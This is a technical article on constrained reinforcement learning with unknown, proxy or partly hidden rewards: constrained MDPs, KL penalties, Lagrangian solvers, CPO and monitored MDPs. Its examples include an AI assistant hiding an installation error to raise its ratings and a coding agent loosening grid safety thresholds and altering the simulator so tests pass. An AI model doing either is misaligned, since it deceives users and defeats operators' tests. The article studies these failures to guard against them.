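# Constrained optimisation of an unknown reward function

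## The problem: maximising a reward that is only partly known, within limits

Constrained optimisation of an unknown reward function is the problem of choosing behaviour that scores well on a goal nobody can fully write down or observe, while keeping within limits. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In a video game, the reward is the score, which the program can read off the screen. Most tasks have no score, and nobody has a formula for a good summary of a news article or a considerate drive across town, so engineers have to work from a rough formula or from what people do and say. Companies that build chatbots face this problem whenever they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximise a reward learned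 from human judgements.

There are two reasons to limit the optimisation. Some things should not happen however high the reward, and a reward function that is only roughly right becomes unreliable when a program optimises it hard. These reasons are easy to confuse because they lead to much the same equations.

### Decision processes, with and without a limit

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state s, the learner takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward by γ for each step it lies in the future. For a car, the state might be its position, its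 speed and the traffic nearby, and the actions would be steering and braking. The learner adjusts its policy π, a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it can expect to collect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply that sum by 1 − γ, so that the weights on all the steps add up to one and the return becomes a weighted average:

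J_R(π) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

(Some works leave the factor out. Returns, costs and thresholds then all grow by 1/(1 − γ), and nothing else changes.)

The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) records how often, with the same discounting, the policy is in state s and takes action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is then the average reward under the occupancy measure, and the proof takes one line:

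J_R(π) = Σₜ (1 − γ) γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛₐ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

The identity only changes the order of summation, adding up rewards by situation instead of by time. It is useful because it separates behaviour, which μ_π fully describes, from what is desirable, which R fully describes. The definition of return combines the two. The return is linear in both μ_π and R, taken separately.

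A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function C(s, a) and a threshold d. Define J_C(π) just like J_R(π), with C in place of R, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the classic treatment. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (March 2020) gives the more familiar example of a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

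The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than it may look. Suppose one policy does no harm in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a harm of 100 in the other, while a second policy does a harm of 0.1 in every run. A CMDP treats the two alike because both have an expected harm of 0.1 per run.

A limit can also make the best policy a random one. Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a motorway (reward 1, cost 1) and a back road (reward 0, cost 0), with a threshold of 0.3 on expected cost. Always taking the motorway exceeds the threshold and never taking it earns nothing, so the best policy is to take it at random on 30% of mornings. A limit can't always be replaced by a change to the reward, because whatever rewards the two roads had, always taking one of them would do at least as well as this random policy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but some CMDPs have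 only randomised ones. Several results in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rely on this difference.

### True reward, proxy reward and distance

The true reward, R, expresses what the designer or user wants. A proxy reward, R̃, is the function that the program optimises instead, either written by hand or fitted to data. A reward model is a proxy, usually a neural network, fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help smooth the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive roughly as people do, the two rise and fall together, so a sensible designer might choose speed as the proxy. But they may stop doing so once a program has searched for ways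 to raise average speed.

The occupancy identity puts a figure on the damage:

J_R̃(π) − J_R(π) = Σₛₐ μ_π(s, a) [R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)]

An error in the proxy matters only in situations that the policy reaches, and it does more harm the more time the policy spends in them. Optimisation makes this worse, because training on the proxy steers the policy towards situations that the proxy overrates.

It therefore helps to measure how far a policy has moved from some trusted starting behaviour, the reference policy π_ref. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a given state is:

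KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The KL divergence of a new policy from the reference policy is zero when the two agree and infinite if the new policy ever does something the reference policy never does. For example, if the reference policy picks the first of two actions one time in a hundred and the new policy picks it half the time, the divergence is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.64, so the order matters.

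### Four ways to see only part of a reward

A learner sometimes cannot observe its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The learner then observes no reward at any step, but the task is unchanged, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. This differs from a task with sparse rewards, such as a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, where the learner observes every reward and most of them are zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates a hidden reward with a row of cells and a button that switches monitoring on but carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell without pressing the button, because the reward counts whether or not it is observed. But the learner can only discover this policy by first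 pressing the button, which is a suboptimal action.

A reward may also be known only through what people do or prefer. Someone who could not define good scrambled eggs can still cook them, or taste two plates and point to the better one. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the first kind of evidence. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, framed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The central difficulty they identified is that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought learning from comparisons to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the choices, and trained a policy on the fitted reward.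 People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Comparisons suit tasks that a person can recognise but not perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

A designer may also write down a reward that is slightly wrong. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dust it collects can do well by tipping the dust out and collecting it again. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) cite that case and add one in which the reward omits something. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach its target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The reward works when she tests it on ground with dirt and grass. Because the test ground has no lava, her reward doesn't account for it sensibly, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive into lava. Hadfield-Menell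 and colleagues conclude that a written reward is evidence about the intended one and should be interpreted in light of the situations its designer had in mind.

Finally, the judge may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that tries to install software for a user and fails. The assistant can let the error message appear or hide it from the user. A user who sees no error message cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the user tends to assume the best, hiding the error raises the assistant's rating, and training on such ratings teaches it to hide errors.

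Real systems combine these. RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons, and that model is a proxy for the true reward. The raters who make the comparisons have often not read the thousand lines of log behind an answer.

Not knowing the reward is different from not knowing the state of the world. A poker player cannot see the other hands but knows what the pot is worth, whereas someone buying a present for a stranger can see everything in the shop but doesn't know what the stranger would like. The standard model for the poker player's problem is the partially observable MDP, in which the learner gets only clues about the state but, as Kazemipour and colleagues point out, still observes every reward. Lang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the policy has access to the full state but the human judge does not, so giving the policy better sensors would not solve the problem. One can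 put both problems in a single form by treating the unknown reward function as a hidden part of the state that never changes. This is mathematically valid but helps less than it seems to, because clues about a hidden card usually turn up as the game goes on, whereas there may never be an observation that bears on the hidden reward.

### The two jobs of a constraint

A constraint can be part of what people want. Lindner and colleagues model drivers' different destinations and tastes as different, unknown rewards. They model what the drivers have in common, keeping a proper distance from other cars and staying in lane, as shared costs with thresholds. Such a threshold sets how much of a risk is acceptable, so people can argue about what it should be.

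A constraint can also guard against error in the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable enough agent loosens those thresholds, which reduces the outage count, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy reward is then high even though the grid is heading for a blackout, a kind of failure called reward hacking. Operators can forbid such changes only if they foresee them. A constraint that keeps the agent close to ways of working that people have already tried, where few outages and a safe grid went together, guards against changes the operators did not foresee.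 In terms of the error formula above, it keeps μ_π where R̃ − R is small. Closeness is only a means of limiting this error, and there is no natural unit for how much of it to require.

Marklund and colleagues prove that such a hedge can help. However few bits of information about the true reward a designer can convey, there is a proxy within that budget and a strength of optimisation for which a policy with a KL penalty does better than any policy chosen without that information. The proof needs only a mild condition, that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It shows that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but not how to find them.

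Mathematically, the two jobs have the same form. Each maximises one quantity while keeping another below a limit, and the usual method for both is to multiply the limited quantity by a weight, its Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that, for methods that protect a policy against tampered inputs, training with a fixed penalty weight is the constrained problem with the multiplier held fixed. A reader therefore cannot tell which job a penalty has just by seeing it in the code.

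Sometimes it has both. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model π, starting from a pretrained model ρ, on the reward

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where x is a prompt, y the model's continuation and r the learned reward. The second term averages out to β times the KL divergence. They gave it more than one purpose. It kept the model within the range where r was valid, which is the hedge. In the tasks about style it was also part of the task: human raters judged the style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. One of their experiments separates the purposes rather well. They replaced the human raters with a known function, a classifier that scored how positive a text was, and optimised it directly. There was no learned reward to be wrong about, and yet optimising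 the score without the KL term would have led to incoherent text. Coherence was something everyone wanted and nobody had put in the reward. Textbooks now tend to give only the hedge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for one, explains the KL penalty in RLHF by the risk that a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

We can distinguish a constraint's jobs by supposing that the true R becomes known. A limit on risk stays, because the risk is no more acceptable than before. A hedge against uncertainty about R should be removed, because it can now only prevent the policy from behaving better.

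A limit on risk fails when the cost function measures the wrong thing, when the threshold is wrong, or when the average cost is acceptable but includes a rare disaster. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying a set of constraints and weights. That seems right, because a cost is as easy to get wrong as a reward. But the objection is weaker when many tasks share the same limits, as in the driving example, because designers don't have to work out the limits again for each new goal.

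Limiting how far a policy can move from a reference policy fails as a hedge against errors in the proxy reward when the reference behaved poorly to begin with, or when the limit is loose enough to allow behaviour that the proxy scores wrongly. If the limit is too tight, the policy learns almost nothing. This kind of limit can't replace a cap on harm, and a cap on harm can't replace it. If a reference policy gives dangerous advice once in every hundred answers, a tight KL limit will keep a new policy close to that rate, even though people wanted a cap on dangerous advice. If a grid operator had relied on a cap on outages, it would only have given the coding agent another reason to loosen the safety thresholds.

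## Solving the constrained problem when reward and cost are given

Most methods for an unknown reward use solvers from an easier problem, in which the learner observes the correct reward and cost and only has to find the best policy within the cost limit. The same solvers also work when the cost is a model learned from human judgements. They have gaps even in the easier problem, and any system that uses them has the same gaps.

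For example, a courier can make each trip slowly, with reward 1 and cost 0, or fast, with reward 3 and cost 1. The average cost per trip may not exceed 0.25. Going fast on a share p of the trips gives an average reward of 1 + 2p and an average cost of p, so the best policy is to go fast on a quarter of the trips, which gives an average reward of 1.5.

### Turning the limit into a price

Larger problems don't yield to inspection like this. The usual approach moves the limit into the objective, using the Lagrangian:

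L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multiplier λ that makes L as small as possible. Against a policy within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. Against a policy over the limit, the opponent can raise λ forever and push L towards minus infinity. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

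max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(π, λ)

The problem becomes easier if we swap the order and fix λ first. Computing D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ) then means solving an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on, and adding the constant λd. D(λ) is never below the best constrained return, because every policy within the limit has L at least as large as its return. D is also convex in λ because it is a maximum of straight lines. Minimising D is known as the dual problem, and it requires a search over only one number per constraint, however large the policy is.

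For the courier, a slow trip is worth 1 and a fast one 3 − λ, so

D(λ) = max(1, 3 − λ) + 0.25λ

This falls from 3 at λ = 0 to 1.5 at λ = 2 and then rises again. The minimum equals the best constrained return. The multiplier at that point is also the rate at which the best return increases with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise the return by 0.02.

The two values can differ, and the difference between them is called the duality gap. Non-convex problems often have a nonzero gap. A CMDP is non-convex in the policy, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns. For example, a driver might get home by turning left at two junctions or by turning right at both. Averaging these two policies means tossing a coin at each junction, which gets the driver home only half the time.

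*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses occupancy measures, in which return and cost are both linear. The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose return and costs are exactly the average of theirs. At the junctions, this third policy chooses a direction at random once and then keeps turning that way. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero. The result approximately holds for neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the occupancy measure shifts by at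 most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Solving a whole MDP for each trial value of λ would take far too long. PPO-Lagrangian instead alternates between improving the policy slightly and adjusting λ slightly. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update. Suppose the courier currently goes fast on 60% of trips and λ is 1.

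The program first runs the current policy and records what happens: an average reward of 2.2 and an average cost of 0.6. It then computes each action's advantage, meaning how far the action's result exceeds the policy's average. Going fast has a reward advantage of 0.8 and a cost advantage of 0.4. Going slowly has −1.2 and −0.6. Subtracting λ times the cost advantage leaves 0.4 for fast and −0.6 for slow. (When actions have delayed effects, a second neural network, the critic, estimates the averages.)

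PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the combined advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of going fast beyond 0.72 earns no further credit in this round.

The last step updates the price, by the rule that Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, also use:

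λ ← max(0, λ + α (measured cost − d))

With a step size α of 0.5, λ goes from 1 to 1.175.

The courier began this round well over the limit and ended it going fast even more often, because λ was still too low. If every update goes as far as the clipping allows, then after four rounds the courier goes fast on practically every trip, at four times the permitted cost. The policy starts going fast less often only at this point, when λ has just passed 2.

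### Why the last policy may be a bad one

Once λ is above 2, going slowly is better on every trip. The cost then drops below 0.25, λ falls back under 2, and going fast becomes better again. A solver that found the exact best policy for each λ would jump between always fast and never fast, and neither solves the problem. At λ = 2 exactly, every policy scores the same, so the courier has no reason to choose 25% over any other share of fast trips. The average over all the rounds does settle down, however.

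Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise stay at a base between them. A policy that tosses a coin at every step solves the task, but no choice of weights makes that policy the only optimal one. With low weights, the agent stays at the base as much as the movement rules allow. With a high weight on one region, it stays there permanently, and at the weights in between, all policies tie. In a long run of the usual alternating training, one multiplier crossed the tie after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy took about 8,000 more to switch, violating the constraint in the meantime.

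Zero duality gap therefore means that the right multiplier gives the right value, but not that it identifies the right policy. Paternain and colleagues presented their theorem as support for the claim that alternating methods converge to the optimal solution, and the same four researchers published the patrol example two years later. Girstl and colleagues still cite the zero gap as a guarantee that Lagrangian training reaches the optimal policy given unlimited data, but it doesn't guarantee this.

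One remedy is to store the policies from every round and draw one at random whenever the system runs. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls such mixtures impractical but notes that most guarantees for these methods apply only to them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets every constraint with probability one and that the return is close to the best possible. But the deployed system still alternates between extremes, which is more acceptable for a patrol robot than for drug dosing.

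Other researchers damp the oscillation itself. In the experiments of *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the final policy of a standard method violated the constraint. A regularised variant damped the oscillation after some early swings, and an "optimistic" variant barely oscillated. An engineering controller that adjusts the multiplier using the size, history and trend of the violation also removed the oscillation, but it ended far from the best return.

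### Constrained policy optimisation

The alternating methods let a policy break the limit and then charge it for doing so. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy along the way within the limit. The obstacle is that nobody knows a new policy's cost before running it. Their method (CPO) estimates it from data that the current policy π_k has already produced, by asking how the new policy's actions would change the cost in the states that π_k visits. Each update solves:

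maximise E[A_R(s, a)] over π

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

Here A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, with states drawn from π_k and actions from π. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because Achiam and colleagues sum costs instead of averaging them. The cost estimate is accurate only near π_k, so the last line confines the search to a trust region around it. The KL limit is measured from the previous policy, so the region moves during training and does not keep the policy near where it started.

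Even this is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. Write x for the change in the network's parameters, g and b for the gradients of return and cost, c for the current excess of cost over the threshold, and H for the curvature of the KL divergence. The problem that CPO actually solves is

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

In two dimensions, the trust region becomes an ellipse around the current parameters, and the cost limit becomes a straight line across it. CPO picks the point in the ellipse, on the permitted side of the line, that raises the return most. It computes the multipliers from scratch at each update, so they don't lag behind changes in the policy. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimated constraints hold.

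Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that the whole ellipse lies on the forbidden side. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which goes to the edge of the ellipse in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how badly one update can break the limit:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it permits an excess of about 1,400 ε_C, whereas costs of at most 1 per step can never total more than 100. Unless ε_C is below about 0.07, the formula rules out nothing. It also applies to the exact update and not to the linearised one that CPO runs, so the case for the method rests mostly on its experiments.

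The results for constrained policy optimisation (CPO) are fairly convincing for simulated robots. Achiam and colleagues rewarded robots for running in a wide circle while limiting their time outside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A method that alternated between equivalent policy updates and updates to a multiplier on the cost usually ended within the limit but exceeded it along the way. In one task, its cost jumped around iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the robot improved faster than the multiplier could rise. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but greatly reduced the reward. Fixed penalties did even worse. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned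 to earn any reward.

CPO also benefited from a safety margin. The researchers added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, and limiting the sum removed almost all of the remaining excess.

### Separate scales for reward and cost

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now often used to train language models and robot controllers, has no critic. It samples several attempts at the same task and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Adding a constraint means choosing whether to subtract λC from the reward before this normalisation or to normalise reward and cost separately and then combine them.

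Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the order matters a good deal. Write Z_R and Z_C for the separately normalised reward and cost, and σ for a standard deviation within the group. Combining first gives each attempt the score

(σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − λ (σ_C / σ_S) Z_C, where S = R − λC

The weight on cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S rather than λ. This weight varies from group to group, and changing the multiplier on one constraint changes σ_S, which changes the weight of every other term. Normalising reward and cost separately gives Z_R − λZ_C, where the weight on cost is the λ set by the update rule.

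If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and one attempt in sixteen breaks the rule, σ_C is only 0.24. Combining reward and cost before scaling them therefore gives the cost a small weight just when violations are becoming rare. With separate scales, the offending attempt lies 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average cost. However, λ now weights cost per standard deviation instead of per unit, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly, so the duality theorem no longer applies directly. If all sixteen attempts break the rule, the costs have no spread and the cost term vanishes.

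Scaling the reward and costs separately helped in practice. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter driving model to satisfy each of several safety rules 99% of the time. On real scenes, it stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of cases with separate scales, compared with 88.7% when they combined the reward and costs before scaling. Its overall driving score was 0.774, compared with 0.743. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding short answers and making correctness a constraint. It got 88.7% of answers right with separate scales and 73.1% without. PPO-Lagrangian, which needs a critic, did about as well on the mathematics (89.1%) and better on the synthetic driving scenes. No version reached 99% on the drivable area, so the threshold engineers set is better read as a target.

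### What an average limit leaves open

The courier's reward for going fast could be wrong. If its true value is −5, perhaps because fast trips ruin the parcels, a courier with no limit always goes fast and has a true return of −5. The constrained courier does better, with 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5, but always going slowly would have earned 1. Nothing in training reveals the mistake, because the solver still settles on λ = 2 and reports a return of 1.5.

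The amount of protection follows from the occupancy measure. Suppose costs are never negative, the proxy overrates some situations by at most e, and each of those situations has a cost of at least c. A policy that satisfies the limit d can spend at most d/c of its time in them, so its true return is at most ed/c below the reported one. For the courier this is 8 × 0.25 = 2, which equals the difference between 1.5 and −0.5.

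The argument depends on the errors being where the cost is high. Suppose instead that fast trips really are worth 3 and slow trips are truly worth −5, because the food arrives cold. The cap on speed then forces bad deliveries, and the constrained courier earns −3 while the unconstrained one earns 3.

Even when the reward and cost are correct, training can push a policy towards rare disasters if the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose the courier can take a shortcut that also earns 3 but has a 1% chance of an accident with a cost of 25. The shortcut's average cost is 0.25, so the constrained solver takes it on every trip and doubles its return. *TRC* (2023) instead uses a trust-region method to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. Over the worst 1% of trips, the average cost is 25 with the shortcut and 1 for the courier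 who goes fast a quarter of the time. The drawback is that estimates of the tail depend on few events, since a thousand trips by the shortcut would produce only about ten accidents.

*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms, measures the cost of each attempt by averaging the predicted chance of a collision over its 16 riskiest moments, so a long stretch of safe movement doesn't lower the cost of a brief crash. But it limits only the average cost across attempts, to 0.2, so many safe attempts can still offset an occasional terrible one.

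Violations during training are a separate problem. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) objects that Lagrangian methods guarantee nothing about the policies they produce before they converge. This matters little in a simulator but a great deal for a robot that learns on a factory floor, and CPO reduces the danger without removing it. *SafeDojo* has the robot arm practise in a learned video model, so its mistakes happen in generated footage. The model and its collision detector are trained on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs include collisions. On a benchmark with obstacles close to the target, the resulting policies' rate of completing tasks without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method.

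### When the state is only partly visible

All these methods assume that the policy sees the state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption while keeping reward and cost known. The test environment is a seven-by-seven grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on an unsafe cell. Instead of its position, it sees one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". The label is sometimes wrong, and the agent's moves do not always go as intended. The threshold on total discounted cost is about 0.692.

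Three planners that know the rules of the grid show what the limit and the missing information each cost:

| Planner | Sees its position | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | No | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Unconstrained | No | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Constrained | Yes | 4.162 | 0.692 |

Respecting the limit reduces the partly blind planner's return by about 12% and nearly halves its time on unsafe cells. Not knowing its position reduces its return more, since even without the limit it earns less than a constrained planner that sees everything. From some unsafe cells, the partly blind planner stays near the boundary of the grid instead of using the central corridor, which takes longer. Its figures are approximate because the planning software cannot handle constraints. Zaccaria and colleagues instead searched for a suitable multiplier, then mixed a policy that met the limit with one that broke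 it, as in the courier example.

Learning the task without knowing the rules is harder. The algorithm treats the last few observations and actions as the state, and alternates policy and multiplier updates as before. The error from discarding older history shrinks geometrically with the length of this window, provided old observations steadily become less relevant to the present. The table of possible histories also grows geometrically with the window's length, and with five labels and four actions, a window reaching back four steps already has 800,000 entries.

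After 10,000 iterations with that window, the policies had an average return of 3.329, close to the planner's 3.426, but exceeded the cost threshold by an average of 0.237, about a third. Setting a stricter threshold during training reduced the cost but also the return, much like CPO's safety margin. The theoretical guarantees again cover only the average over all iterations, and Zaccaria and colleagues leave the safety of the final policy to future work.

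## Learning by acting when some rewards stay hidden

PPO-Lagrangian and similar solvers learn from a reward that arrives after every action. A household robot won't always receive one, because its owner goes out and its sensors cover only some of the rooms. If it spills water in an unmonitored kitchen, it doesn't see the penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a model in which every action has a reward but the learner only sometimes sees it.

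### Environment and monitor

A monitored MDP joins two processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP with a state s_E, an action a_E and a reward r_E. The monitor has a state s_M, such as whether the owner is at home, and actions a_M, such as asking for feedback. It also has a reward r_M, often a small charge for being monitored. After each step the learner sees r_M but not necessarily r_E. It sees an observed reward r̂_E, which can be the symbol ⊥, meaning that no reward appeared. The monitor is truthful if it never distorts a reward:

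r̂_E = r_E or r̂_E = ⊥

The learner has to maximise the discounted sum of r_E + r_M, including any r_E it never sees. The monitor affects what the learner observes but not r_E itself, so a robot that has seen the penalty for a spill once can assume the same penalty applies in an empty kitchen. Treating the missing penalty as delayed until the owner comes home would work less well, because the floor may have dried by then and the penalty might never arrive.

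Counting a missing reward as zero can lead a learner to choose the worse option. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places in a row, A, B and C, where the learner can request monitoring for free. A round trip between B and C has rewards of +1 and −1, a total of 0. A round trip between A and B has rewards of +2 and −10, a total of −8. A learner that counts missing rewards as zero requests monitoring only on the legs with a positive reward. It then values the trip between A and B at 2 and the trip between B and C at 1, so it goes back and forth between A and B.

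Ignoring the unmonitored steps also fails. In a small grid where a button switches the monitor on and off, a learner that updated only on observed rewards moved at random whenever the monitor was off. The successful learner recorded the average reward it had observed for each state and action, and used that average when the reward was hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy in a finite problem if the monitor never shows a false reward, the learner can keep returning to every state, and every reward can be observed under some circumstances.

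Monitored MDPs build on partial monitoring, a theory of repeated one-step choices in which the feedback may not reveal the payoff. For example, a shop that posts a price learns whether a customer bought, but not how much the customer would have paid. Monitored MDPs add states, so an action can change what the learner observes many steps later.

### Problems the learner cannot tell apart

Kazemipour and colleagues define a set [M] that contains the true problem M and every other problem that differs from it only in the rewards the learner can never see. These problems all have the same states, actions, dynamics, monitor and observable rewards, so the learner can't distinguish between them, however much data it collects.

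Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every member of the set. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the learner can never know whether its policy is the best one. If no reward ever appears, the problem is hopeless, because any policy could be optimal. (Kazemipour and colleagues are stricter and call a problem unsolvable as soon as one reward can never appear.)

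Their example has three paths. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the learner never observes which. They propose following the minimax-optimal policy:

maximise over π the minimum over M′ in [M] of J_M′(π)

Lowering a hidden reward can never raise a policy's return, so every policy's return is lowest when all hidden rewards equal the lowest possible reward, r_min. Setting them to r_min gives an ordinary MDP, M↓, and solving it gives the minimax-optimal policy. In the example, this policy takes the gold.

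This caution can lower the average reward. In a larger test grid, Kazemipour and colleagues set the rewards at −10 for the snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the chest. With those values, going left would be better on average if the probability that the chest was there were above about 92%, but the minimax rule rejects it even at 99%, because it doesn't use probabilities. The rule's choice also depends on r_min, which the designer sets. If r_min were above 0.1, the learner would go left every time. A less cautious rule takes the worst case only over rewards that are correlated with a proxy.

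### Why optimism fails

The standard rule for exploration is optimism, which means acting as if anything uncertain were good. MBIE-EB, an algorithm for ordinary MDPs, does this by adding a bonus to the average reward R̄ observed so far:

R̃(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + β / √N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after a hundred, so the learner gradually stops taking an action that turns out badly. If the reward may be hidden, N must count only the tries on which the learner saw the reward. The learner never sees the reward on the left-hand path, so N stays at zero there, the bonus never shrinks, and the learner keeps going left forever.

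Optimism can also fail when the learner could observe every reward by accepting a penalty. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example with a small coin near the start of a row of cells and a large one at the far end. An optimistic learner begins with the same high estimate for both coins and takes the nearer one. With monitoring off, it sees no reward, so its estimate doesn't change and it takes the same coin again. It never presses the button that turns monitoring on, which carries a penalty. Posterior sampling, which draws a plausible version of the problem at random and acts optimally for it, fails in the same way if pressing the button is suboptimal in every plausible version.

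Their alternative, Directed Exploration-Exploitation (Directed-E²), chooses where to explore without using estimated rewards. At step t, it finds the state-action pair it has tried the fewest times, N. If (log t)/N exceeds a fixed threshold, it goes to that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. It therefore presses the button eventually. But if a reward is never observed, Directed-E² keeps its initial estimate of that reward.

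### Monitored MBIE-EB, step by step

Kazemipour and colleagues adapt MBIE-EB in three steps. The first is to give each unknown quantity its own bonus:

R̃_basic = R̄_E + R̄_M + β_E / √N(s_E, a_E) + β_M / √N(s_M, a_M) + β / √N(s, a)

N(s_E, a_E) counts only the tries on which the environment's reward appeared, regardless of the monitor's state. The final bonus is for uncertainty about where actions lead. Its N counts every try of the combined action a in the combined state s.

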